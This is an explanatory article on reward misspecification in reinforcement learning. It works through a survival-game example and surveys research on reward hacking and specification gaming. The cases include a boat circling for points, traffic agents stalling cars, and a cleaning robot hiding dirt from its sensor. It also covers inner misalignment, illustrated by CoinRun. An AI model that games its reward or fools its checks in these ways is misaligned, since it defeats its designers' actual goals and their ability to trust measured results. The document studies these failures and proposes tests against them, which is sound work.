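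Nguyen and Gonzalez, in *Effects of Decision Complexity in Goal-seeking Gridworlds*, tested how long such a lag can last. Their agents searched an 11 by 11 grid containing four objects, one worth much more than the others. An agent could consume only one object per game, and each step cost 0.01 points. The valuable object was always five steps away, while the distance to the nearest poor one varied. When the poor object was one step away, two standard learners (Q-learning and the closely related SARSA) picked the valuable object in fewer than 5 percent of their first 500 games. The researchers then gave them 3,000 games with the same rewards, and their choices improved. The reward had favoured the valuable object from the start, so the agents needed more practice.

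Nguyen and Gonzalez suspect that the agents learned slowly because each update passes value back by only one step. They also tested a learner, modelled on human memory, that credits the final outcome equally to every move in a game. It chose the valuable object in roughly 70 percent of games. That makes their explanation plausible, though the two kinds of learner differ in other ways.

### Rewarded actions that reinforce themselves

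Many modern agents use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of choosing the action with the highest value in a table. In the simplest version, the agent makes the actions it has just taken more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. If all rewards are positive, every action it takes becomes more likely, including those it should stop taking.

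In the game with a single choice, this should work well on average. Eating earns eight times as much as discarding, and the average push towards eating is eight times as strong as the average push towards discarding, whatever the agent's current habits. But the agent learns only from the games it plays. If it discards in 99 games out of 100, it has about a 37 percent chance of not eating at all in its next hundred games. Each game in which it discards makes eating slightly less likely. The probability of eating never reaches zero, but it can become so small that training ends before the agent eats again, which effectively locks in the action it sampled most.

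The usual protection is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the agent's expected return, from the return it actually gets. For an agent that nearly always discards, the baseline is about 0.1. Another discard then counts as zero, so even a hundred games of discarding don't strengthen the habit, while a meal counts as 0.7.

A baseline doesn't help the agent find food. It is used to reduce the variance of the updates and leaves their average unchanged, as Vastola and Rajan (2026) note in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. They studied a mathematical model of an agent that learns to pursue a target and gets a large reward only if it ends up close. They followed the average update exactly, so sampling noise played no part. Learning was still very slow when the target was small, and the time it took grew exponentially with the agent's initial error.

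In their model, holding the reward back until the end of a long series of moves did much less harm. That result may not carry over to the survival game. Their agent can take any route because the reward depends mostly on where it finishes, whereas the trip for food requires the right choice at each of twenty steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 12 percent of its trips. At 80 percent, it completes about 1 percent, so even a modest drift towards discarding along the way can prevent most of its meals.

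### Clipped rewards

Sometimes the training program changes the reward before the agent learns from it. The best-known case is DQN, a 2015 program that combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play dozens of Atari video games. Its developers wanted to use the same settings for every game, but one game might give a single point at a time and another more than a thousand, so they clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping makes the agent maximize how often it gets a reward instead of its total reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as an ordinary pill.

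Clipping can turn a good reward into a bad one. If a meal earns 30 points and a discard earns 1, eating has the higher return, about 136 compared with 100 for discarding. If the program clips the meal's reward to 1 point, the return from eating falls to about 4.5, so discarding has the higher return. Clipping would have made no difference if the designer had divided both rewards by 30, making them 1 and 1/30.

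If rewards are changed before they reach the learning algorithm, an agent can find the best policy for the rewards it receives and still seem to have explored too little. Value iteration on the original rewards will show that eating is optimal, so a designer who sees the agent throwing stones may conclude that it didn't explore enough. The log should therefore record each reward as it reaches the learning algorithm, and the designer should use those numbers to calculate the best policy.

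Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It estimates the average and spread of the values the network is learning to predict, and uses these estimates to rescale the values for training. Whenever the estimates change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same. All values are rescaled in the same way, so a ghost remains worth more than a pill.

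Pop-Art was first tested on a problem with one rare, very large number. A network had to learn to output whole numbers, nearly all of them below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with small adjustments because large ones did damage whenever the rare number came up, so the network learned the common numbers slowly. Pop-Art could make adjustments ten times as large and did much better. A network that encounters a rare meal among thousands of discards is in a similar position.

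The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 Atari games. The median improvement was only 0.4 percent, but behaviour changed a lot in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pills, while the agent with Pop-Art hunted ghosts and scored higher.

Restoring the true reward sizes did not always help. In Time Pilot, the agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. It scored more in the long run, so clipping happened to favour the many small rewards, which were the better choice in this game. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a short horizon partly explains the Pop-Art agent's lower score, since a discount factor of 0.99 covers only a dozen or so seconds of play.

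Later agents have often kept the full rewards and rescaled what the network learns from them. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent that learned 57 Atari games without clipping, while the agents it was compared with learned nothing on at least half of them. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) rescales the errors the network learns from, and discusses a non-linear transformation that shrinks large errors and leaves small ones alone. Clipping still gave the highest mean score in one of its comparisons, which the paper attributes to the fact that a player can do well in many Atari games by collecting as many rewards as possible.

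Even with rescaling, an agent's performance can depend on the size of its rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a common policy-gradient learner, A2C, on a simple game called Catch. With the original rewards, A2C scored about 0.99 without Pop-Art rescaling and about 0.97 with it. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 cut plain A2C's score to almost zero, but the version with Pop-Art scored above 0.99. Dividing every reward by 1,000 made both versions play about as badly as an agent that moves at random.

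Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, which gives the designer another easy test. If the agent stops throwing stones when every reward is ten times larger or smaller, the relative size of the rewards can't fully explain the stone throwing, and the designer should look at the learning algorithm.

### People who prefer the more frequent reward

People can also favour an option because it has rewarded them more often, even when another gives more reward on average. In *Learning reward frequency over reward probability* (Don, Otto and colleagues, 2019), participants chose between options A and B, which gave a reward 65 and 35 percent of the time, or between C and D, which gave one 75 and 25 percent of the time. They saw the first pair twice as often. When they later chose between A and C, most preferred A, although C was more likely to give a reward.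 In an earlier version with 33 students, described in *A Case of Divergent Predictions* (Worthy, Otto and colleagues, 2018), the students chose C only 40 percent of the time. A learning rule that adds up past rewards, letting old ones fade, predicts the preference for A, because A had produced about 69 rewards per person and C about 41. A rule that averages them predicts a preference for C. Q-learning is closer to the averaging rule, since repetition alone can't push an entry above its true value. Hu, Don and Worthy (2025) repeated the task with rewards that varied more or less widely in *Distributional dual-process model predicts strategic shifts in decision-making under uncertainty*. According to their summary, *Capturing Strategic Shifts in An Uncertain World*, people preferred the more frequent option only when the variation was high. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent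 decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) proposes instead that biases of this kind arise because merely repeating a choice makes people more likely to make it again.

### A card the agent stopped taking

An agent that has learned to avoid an option may keep avoiding it after the option has become good. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. The agent won 73 percent of its games at the highest difficulty. With one of the game's characters, it took Forgotten Ritual, a card that provided energy for playing other cards, in three out of four opportunities.

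Then the game's developers changed Forgotten Ritual so that it gave energy only if the player had already removed another card from the fight that turn. The agent didn't learn to remove a card before playing Forgotten Ritual. Within about 35 million decisions it was choosing Forgotten Ritual half as often, and it soon stopped choosing it at all.

The researchers next restored the card's old rule and offered the card to the agent 156 times. The agent never took it. When training resumed, the agent kept refusing the card for roughly another 200 million decisions. It needed 400 to 500 million to take the card about half as often as it once had, so the recovery was more than ten times slower than the loss. The recovery began when the game itself put a copy of the card into the agent's hand on a few occasions. Until then, the agent had no new experience that could have corrected its low estimate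 of the card's value. Wang and colleagues compare this to the "hot-stove effect" in people, who avoid whatever once hurt them and so never find out that it has become safe.

Several explanations that would apply to the stone-thrower don't fit here. The agent did not discount later rewards, so the delay before a win was no reason to ignore the card. Winning earned a reward of 1 and progress earned small bonuses, but an agent trained without the bonuses for nearly a billion decisions played equally well. The training method used an estimate of the expected reward as a baseline and gave the agent a small incentive to keep its choices varied, but neither prevented the card from disappearing.

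It is less clear how much neglecting the card hurt the agent. The agent had already made up for its losses after the update without using the card, so it may have had little to gain from returning to it. But it eventually returned to the card under the same reward, which suggests that the card was worth taking all along.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test similar to putting food in the agent's hand. They looked for moments when the agent held both the weakened card, Forgotten Ritual, and another card that could activate it. The agent seldom played the activating card first. When the researchers played it for the agent, the agent often then played Forgotten Ritual, so it could recognize a benefit one step away.

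They did get the agent to try a group of related cards it had been neglecting. In half of its training games they forced it to take these cards whenever the game offered them, and they excluded the forced choices from the learning signal. In the other half the agent chose freely, and it began to pick the cards, starting with one that is useful alone, then one that depends on the first, and then one that depends on both. A designer could do the same with the stone-thrower by walking it to the food in half of its games. In its free games, the agent should then start to make the trip if the reward favours eating, and go back to its stones if the reward favours discarding.

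Suppose a designer corrects a wrong reward by lowering the reward for a discard from 0.1 to 0.04, then goes on training the same agent. Eating is now the best policy, but the agent stopped seeking food long ago and may take a very long time to try it again. The designer might conclude that the new reward doesn't work either. Training a fresh agent, or forcing the old one to make some trips for food, is a fairer test of the correction.

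## Why a badly weighted reward counts as misspecification

Lowering the reward for a discard from 0.1 to 0.04 only makes sense if 0.1 was a mistake. One could argue that it wasn't, because the designer rewarded a meal ten times as much as a discard.

The designer wants an agent that stays fed, but when each discard earns 0.1, the written reward gives endless discarding a return of 10 and constant eating a return of 4.5. An effective learner finds the policy with the higher return, so it discards stones until it starves. A better learner would find that policy sooner and follow it more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

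Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, separate faulty rewards from other failures in the same way. Each of their small test games has a reward that the agent receives and a "performance function", hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. They call a game a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if the two are identical but the agent still struggles. An agent can earn more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, so training at least pushes it towards what the designer wants. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. The stone-thrower, for example, would lose more than half its return by switching to meals.

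### Two policies ranked in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this kind of mismatch into a formal definition. They compare two reward functions, such as the written reward and one that expresses what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

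J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could follow.

Suppose a survival game lasts 100 steps and rewards are not discounted. One agent discards on every step and never eats. Another walks to the food, eats once at step 20, and then does nothing.

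| Policy | Return under the written reward | Share of time fed |
|---|---|---|
| Discards 100 times | 10 | 0% |
| Eats once | 1 | 50% |

One can express the task metric as a second reward that gives 1 point for every step on which the agent has eaten within the last fifty steps. The first agent scores higher than the other agent under the written reward but lower under the second reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

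The definition is very strict. If a discard earns 0.04, the first agent still gets 4 points to the second agent's 1, so the pair is still hackable, even though the best policy in this game is now to eat five meals. At 0.009 the first agent gets 0.9 points, so the two agents are in the right order. But a clumsy agent that finds one meal in a thousand games averages 0.001 points per game. It scores far below the agent that only discards under the written reward, although it does slightly better on the task metric. However small the reward for discarding, a clumsy enough agent will produce a reversal like this.

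Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can follow any policy, including partly random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum. Each state and action has a count of how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so a reward function is a set of weights on the counts. By slightly changing its action probabilities, an agent can shift the counts a little in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two reward functions rank policies the same way, some small shift increases one return and decreases the other.

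The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for the set of all policies whose returns are within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that are nearly, but not fully, deterministic.

More proxies are safe if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, for example because it never acts at random. If the stone-thrower had to choose between always discarding and always eating, with a discount factor of 0.99, any discard reward below 0.045 would be safe. The paper gives an example with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, but the written reward is 1 for each room. This pair of rewards is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the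 written reward is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

Safe proxies are thus very rare, but a hackable reward does not always cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts behaviours that training would hardly ever discover. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They still recommend checking a trained policy before using it, instead of relying on the reward it learned from.

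The definition alone can't show that 0.1 is a bad reward for discarding, since 0.04 fails it too. But at 0.1, unlike at 0.04, the reversal includes the optimal policy. The agent with the highest return under the written reward never eats, so it gets the lowest possible score on the task metric.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* sorts faulty rewards into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic control:

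- In a misweighting, the written reward covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A designer who wants short commutes and low emissions might penalize acceleration too little.
- In an ontological misspecification, the written reward uses a different measure for the same idea, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commute time.
- In a scope misspecification, the written reward covers too small an area or period. A city that measures speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

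The stone-thrower's reward is misweighted if the designer cares a little about a clear pack and a lot about meals. If a clear pack matters only because it helps the agent eat, the correct weight for a discard is zero, and the designer has also mistaken a means for an end. Either way, the reward already includes meals, so the designer can fix it by changing a weight.

The paper's experiments included four misweighted rewards. In traffic control, one reward penalized acceleration too little and another penalized lane changes too little. The reward in a simulated COVID outbreak gave too little weight to health harms, and the reward in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane, gave too little weight to smooth movement. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest having at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

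| Kind of fault | Rewards tested | Cases where larger networks got less true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

Among the misweightings, only the low penalty for lane changes hurt larger networks, with the true reward dropping suddenly at a certain network size. The ontological faults did more damage. When average speed replaced commute time, small networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so the many cars already on the highway could keep moving quickly.

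Network size is only one measure of capability, though. In Riverraid, larger networks did no worse, but longer training eventually did harm. The written and true rewards rose together at first, so an early check would have found nothing wrong, but later the true reward fell as the written one kept rising. So in two of the four misweighted cases, agents that were more capable in some respect did worse.

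The researchers also built a collection of trained traffic and COVID agents to test ways of detecting bad behaviour. One of the researchers labelled each agent by comparing its true reward with that of the others. In the two misweighted traffic settings, 16 of the 22 agents with a clear label were "problematic", compared with 22 of 52 in the other settings. The labels were relative and the collection left out ambiguous agents, so these figures are not failure rates. But they do suggest that misweighting is sometimes a more serious fault than it appears to be in the first table.

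The break-even calculation may explain why results vary so much between misweighted rewards. A wrong weight does little harm until it is wrong enough to change which policy is best. In the survival game, an agent that finds the optimal policy behaves the same whether a discard earns 0.01 or 0.04, but at 0.1 it stops eating.

Checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together doesn't rule out the problem. In most of the paper's settings, they were positively correlated across runs of the same agent, and agents still exploited the written reward. The survival game could also look safe early in training, because an agent that empties its pack has room for food. Discarding and eating might then increase together until the agent learns to pick up stones just to throw them away.

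Later work shows that a reward can be badly weighted even if no designer chose the weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses rewards that a program learns from people's choices between pairs of moves. The common method assumes that people judge only the reward earned during the moves, but they may also consider how promising the resulting state is. The paper proves that if they do, then with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value plus a constant. In the paper's three-state environment, the best policy under such a reward stays at the instrumental goal forever. This happens for any final prize above about 1.01 points if an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. The proof covers comparisons of single moves. Comparisons of longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value,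 which the paper shows can be enough to cause the same failure.

### Two boat races

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the CoastRunners agent, which circled in a lagoon instead of finishing its race. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets and does not directly reward progress around the course. Most people would try to finish the race anyway, but the agent had only the score to learn from.

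Circling earned more than finishing could have, so the problem was in the written reward. It is closer to an ontological misspecification than a misweighting, because the reward used points for targets as a proxy for progress in the race. The survival game's reward measures the right thing, meals, and its only flaw is that it gives them too little weight.

Leike and colleagues built a simplified version of the boat race on a small grid. The agent receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The hidden performance function measures how far the agent gets around the track in 100 steps, counting clockwise movement as positive and anticlockwise as negative. An agent can repeatedly step off an arrow tile and back onto it, which earns as much reward as driving laps but makes no progress.

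The researchers trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow (a successor to DQN), on this game. They ran each one twenty times for a million steps and excluded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to move back and forth, which earned a high reward but a poor performance score. The researchers say this is not the agents' fault, because they had no way of knowing that the goal was to complete laps.

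The two behaviours earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer laps. A tie between two policies does not make a pair of rewards hackable, but a small change in one policy is enough to turn this tie into a reversal. An agent that drives laps and occasionally pauses earns less than one that moves back and forth without stopping, even though it gets much further around the track.

### When the agent never learned the better action

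One possible defence of the written reward is that a learner can do badly under a reward even when the reward is right. If every bad result counted as misspecification, the word would mean only that training had gone badly. The agent that went to a pit worth 5 points supports this defence, since the goal was worth more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* mentions three Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents repeated a loop that paid a small reward each time. It describes these loops as suboptimal, so the agents could have earned more under the same reward.

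This defence works when a discard earns 0.04 but fails when it earns 0.1. At 0.1, even an agent that had eaten thousands of meals and estimated their value perfectly would earn more of the written reward by going back to its stones.

Even at 0.04, the discard reward is partly responsible for the failure. Skalse and colleagues avoid assuming that an agent finds the optimal policy, because learning often stops short of it. An agent can keep raising its return by discarding more, without eating once. If discards earned nothing, the agent might still have trouble finding food, but it could not settle for a steady reward from discarding. A designer can reasonably call this an exploration failure and still blame the discard reward for making it more likely.

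### Rewards as a way of training habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to treating reward as a measure of how good each outcome is. According to Turner, a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin, the agent gets better at noticing trash and putting it away, but it doesn't necessarily want someone to press the button.

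Turner also rejects the usual appeal to proofs that a learner will eventually find the optimal policy. Those proofs assume the agent explores very thoroughly, and an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would quickly destroy itself.

On this view, the stone-thrower throws stones because it discarded objects early and often, and each reward made it more likely to do so again. It never compares a return of 10 with one of 4.5. A designer who treats the reward as a statement of the goal might get the ranking right and still train the wrong habit, as happened with a discard reward of 0.04. The designer would do well to follow Turner's advice and ask which habits the rewards will build.

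But a reward can be misspecified even if the agent doesn't want reward or know that it exists. Misspecification concerns how the written reward and the task metric rank behaviours, and the written reward's ranking matters because training uses that reward. If discarding has a higher return than eating, a policy-gradient method favours discarding more strongly on average, whatever goes on inside the agent. A commenter on Turner's essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but notes that training typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward.

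In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan ahead with a model of the environment. The stone-thrower in the original example uses Q-learning, and its small game is close to the conditions that the proofs require. The agent can try everything because it reappears in the camp whenever it starves. Turner's warning about exploration matters more in a larger game, where the break-even reward still shows which behaviour the written reward favours but can't be used to predict which habit the agent will form.

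### When to speak of inner misalignment

"Inner misalignment" means that an agent has learned a goal that differs from the written reward. The stone-thrower can seem to be an example. Its designer made a meal worth ten discards, which looks sensible, yet the agent behaves as if only discards mattered.

Agents can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Turner points out that training on a reward also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in a game, an agent that seeks red objects will do just as well as one that seeks the goal. Something similar happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped well, but it ignored the coin and kept heading right.

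The stone-thrower with a discard reward of 0.1 is different because its behaviour agrees with the written reward, which doesn't match what the designer wanted. With a discard reward of 0.04, the agent departs from what the written reward favours, but its lack of experience with food is enough to explain this. To show that such an agent has learned a different goal, the designer would have to show that it knows how to get food but pursues something else.

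Suppose the designer trains an agent in a game where food always grows beside a red rock, and the reward favours eating. Once the agent eats reliably, the designer moves the food a few steps away from the rock, where the agent can still see and reach it. If the agent walks to the rock and waits there, it has probably learned to seek the rock.

| Label | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Misspecification | A script that fetches food as quickly as possible does well on the task metric but has a lower return than the agent |
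| Exploration failure | The script has a higher return than the agent, and the agent switches to eating after enough practice near the food |
| Inner misalignment | The agent has mastered eating under a reward that favours it, but skilfully pursues something else when the surroundings change |

The label affects what the designer tries next. Training in more varied surroundings could help the agent that seeks the red rock, because the rock would no longer be a reliable guide to food. It would not help an agent that earns 0.1 for each stone it discards, because that agent would learn to discard stones in more places.

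## How experts write such rewards and how to test one before training

The designer of the survival game chose reward values that looked sensible compared with each other but never added them up over a whole game. People trained in reinforcement learning make the same mistake. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which thirty practitioners each wrote a reward for a game small enough to solve exactly. About half of the rewards were wrong in at least one version of the game.

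### A game in which drinking competes with eating

Booth and colleagues adapted the game, Hungry Thirsty, from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). It takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. On each of 200 steps the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

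The task metric is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. To do well, the agent has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty, and go back for water.

The written reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write such a reward as [a, b, c, d]. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives a point for every step without hunger.

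Drinking has the same role here as discarding in the survival game. The agent has to drink before it can eat, but drinking doesn't reduce its hunger. If b is positive, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns b on almost every step until the game ends. The value of c matters much less, because a thirsty agent can't eat and is hungry again one step later.

### What thirty practitioners wrote

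The participants came from four US research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 22 were doctoral or master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten on the task metric.

Booth and colleagues then checked each reward without relying on the trained agent. They used value iteration to calculate the best policy under the participant's reward and discount factor. They then compared that policy's score on the task metric with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. If the scores matched, the reward was valid for that layout.

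| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water as far apart as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The researchers told participants that the reward should work wherever the food and water were. They switched to the smaller grid after watching the first twelve people struggle.

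Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and the transcripts suggest why they made errors. In 83 percent of the sessions, the participant ranked the states from worst to best and gave the best state the highest number. Only 30 percent of the sessions included a remark about how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state, and some sessions included both. But a learner adds up its rewards over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that it has to keep leaving.

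Booth and colleagues think the experts wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected accumulation. They infer this from the transcripts and did not test whether a reminder about accumulation would have helped. They studied only one game and counted anyone who had passed an in-depth course as an expert. On the other hand, few real tasks have a reward with only four numbers.

Most participants didn't need to invent a reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric. Even so, 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

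### Two rewards for standing at the water

One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], ranks the four states as P25 intended, but Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under it is to drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, and every drink leaves the agent free of thirst on that step. Ignoring discounting and the time limit, an agent that only drinks earns 0.3 per step.

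A successful trip for food takes 29 steps on average:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eating without thirst | 9 | 9 |
| Eating and becoming thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walking back thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |

The total is 2.65, or about 0.09 per step, so even a successful trip earns less than a third as much per step as drinking. Most trips also fail, because the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of covering nine steps without becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty, it has to turn back and loses a point on every step. Counting the failed trips, the average falls to about −0.08 per step.

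Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found this reward valid when food and water were in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. The same calculation gives these rewards per step:

| Reward | Drinking forever | Fetching food 3 steps away | Fetching food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

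P23's reward clearly favours fetching food when the food is nearby and drinking when it is far away. A designer who had tested it only with the food nearby would have seen a well-fed agent and missed the switch to drinking. P25's reward favours the two almost equally even when the food is nearby.

P23 was one of the few people who saw the problem. P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water" instead of looking for food, and added that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty makes this worse. P23's final submission still contained both the reward and the penalty.

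The remark about the penalty is right, and it explains why P25's reward is harder to repair. If b were zero in P23's reward, drinking would earn nothing and fetching food from nine steps away would earn about 0.2 per step, so the agent would eat. With the same change to P25's reward, a successful trip would still lose 0.35 points, because the nine thirsty steps back cancel nine steps of eating. The agent would do better to stay at the water and earn nothing.

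### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the learner the designer used. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward, ten agents for each, and ranked the versions by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the versions again.

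The rankings had little in common. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since there were only ten agents per reward. But the researchers ran the most extreme cases another thousand times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent roughly 94,000 steps of training without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and roughly 13,000 at 0.99.

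Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Over a million training steps, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave an average of 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but 107 with A2C. The researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were valid in easy layouts. The two most similar, A2C and PPO, had a tau of only 0.25. The best reward for both was the task metric.

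These scores include the time an agent spends learning, so a low score often means that the agent failed to learn, rather than that the reward favours the wrong policy. A designer who edits a reward until one agent behaves well can't tell whether the edits corrected the reward or just suited that agent. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with the researchers' DDQN agents, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards: a fixed one that defines the task, and another that the designer may adjust to help a particular algorithm learn.

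Sometimes the adjusted reward is necessary. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) describe an agent that searches three corridors for a worm it can see only when it gets there. A new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one, but the agent's model of the game left this out. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 60 in the same number of steps. The best reward the researchers found gave far more weight to doing things the agent had not done recently than to eating, and with it the agent ate about 409. This bonus was hard to exploit because immediately repeating an action in the same place earned nothing.

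In another of their experiments, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. Of the 54,000 rewards they searched, the best one made opening a box somewhat rewarding in itself. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat. A reward for a useful step can therefore help or harm depending on its size, so a designer who adds one needs a way to check it.

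### Finding the cheapest paid loop

The quickest check can be done on paper. The designer lists everything that earns a positive reward and works out the fewest steps the agent would need to earn each one again. Dividing each reward by that number of steps gives a reward per step, which the designer compares with the reward per step for doing the task properly. If repeating any of the listed rewards earns more per step, the reward design fails the check, unless the game limits how often the agent can repeat it.

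In the survival game, the designer would compare 0.1 per step for discarding with 0.05 for eating. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer would compare the b per step earned by drinking with the average reward per step over a whole trip for food, including trips that fail. Discounting shifts the exact threshold, as the break-even formula shows, but the simple comparison is enough to identify the problem in both the stone-thrower and P25.

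The list should include loops that undo their own work, such as picking up a stone in order to drop it. It should also include doing nothing, because an agent that stays where it is may avoid penalties it would have to accept on the way to a larger reward, as P25's reward shows when b is zero.

This check only covers loops the designer thinks of. For example, the boat's designers missed the loop in which it circled in a lagoon. A computer search can find loops nobody listed if the game is small enough.

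### Solving a small version exactly

The designer can build a small version of the task with the same rewards and calculate the best policy by value iteration, as Booth and colleagues did. The calculation should use the learner's discount factor. The designer then looks at what this policy does and scores it on the task metric.

The miniature should use the worst layout the agent might face. Eleven of the thirty participants wrote a reward that worked with food and water in adjacent corners but failed with them as far apart as possible. Distance slows the task but not the action that earns the small rewards, so a layout with everything close together hides this mistake. For the survival game, the designer would put the food as far away as it ever grows and assume the lowest success rate a competent agent would have.

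When the task is too large to solve, the designer can fall back on scripts. Before training there is no agent to compare with, so the designer writes one script that does the job and another that cheats. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, did this before training a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. Osei ran both scripts on twenty random layouts:

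| Script | Squares that pass the sensor | Dirt delivered to the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Delivers the dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |

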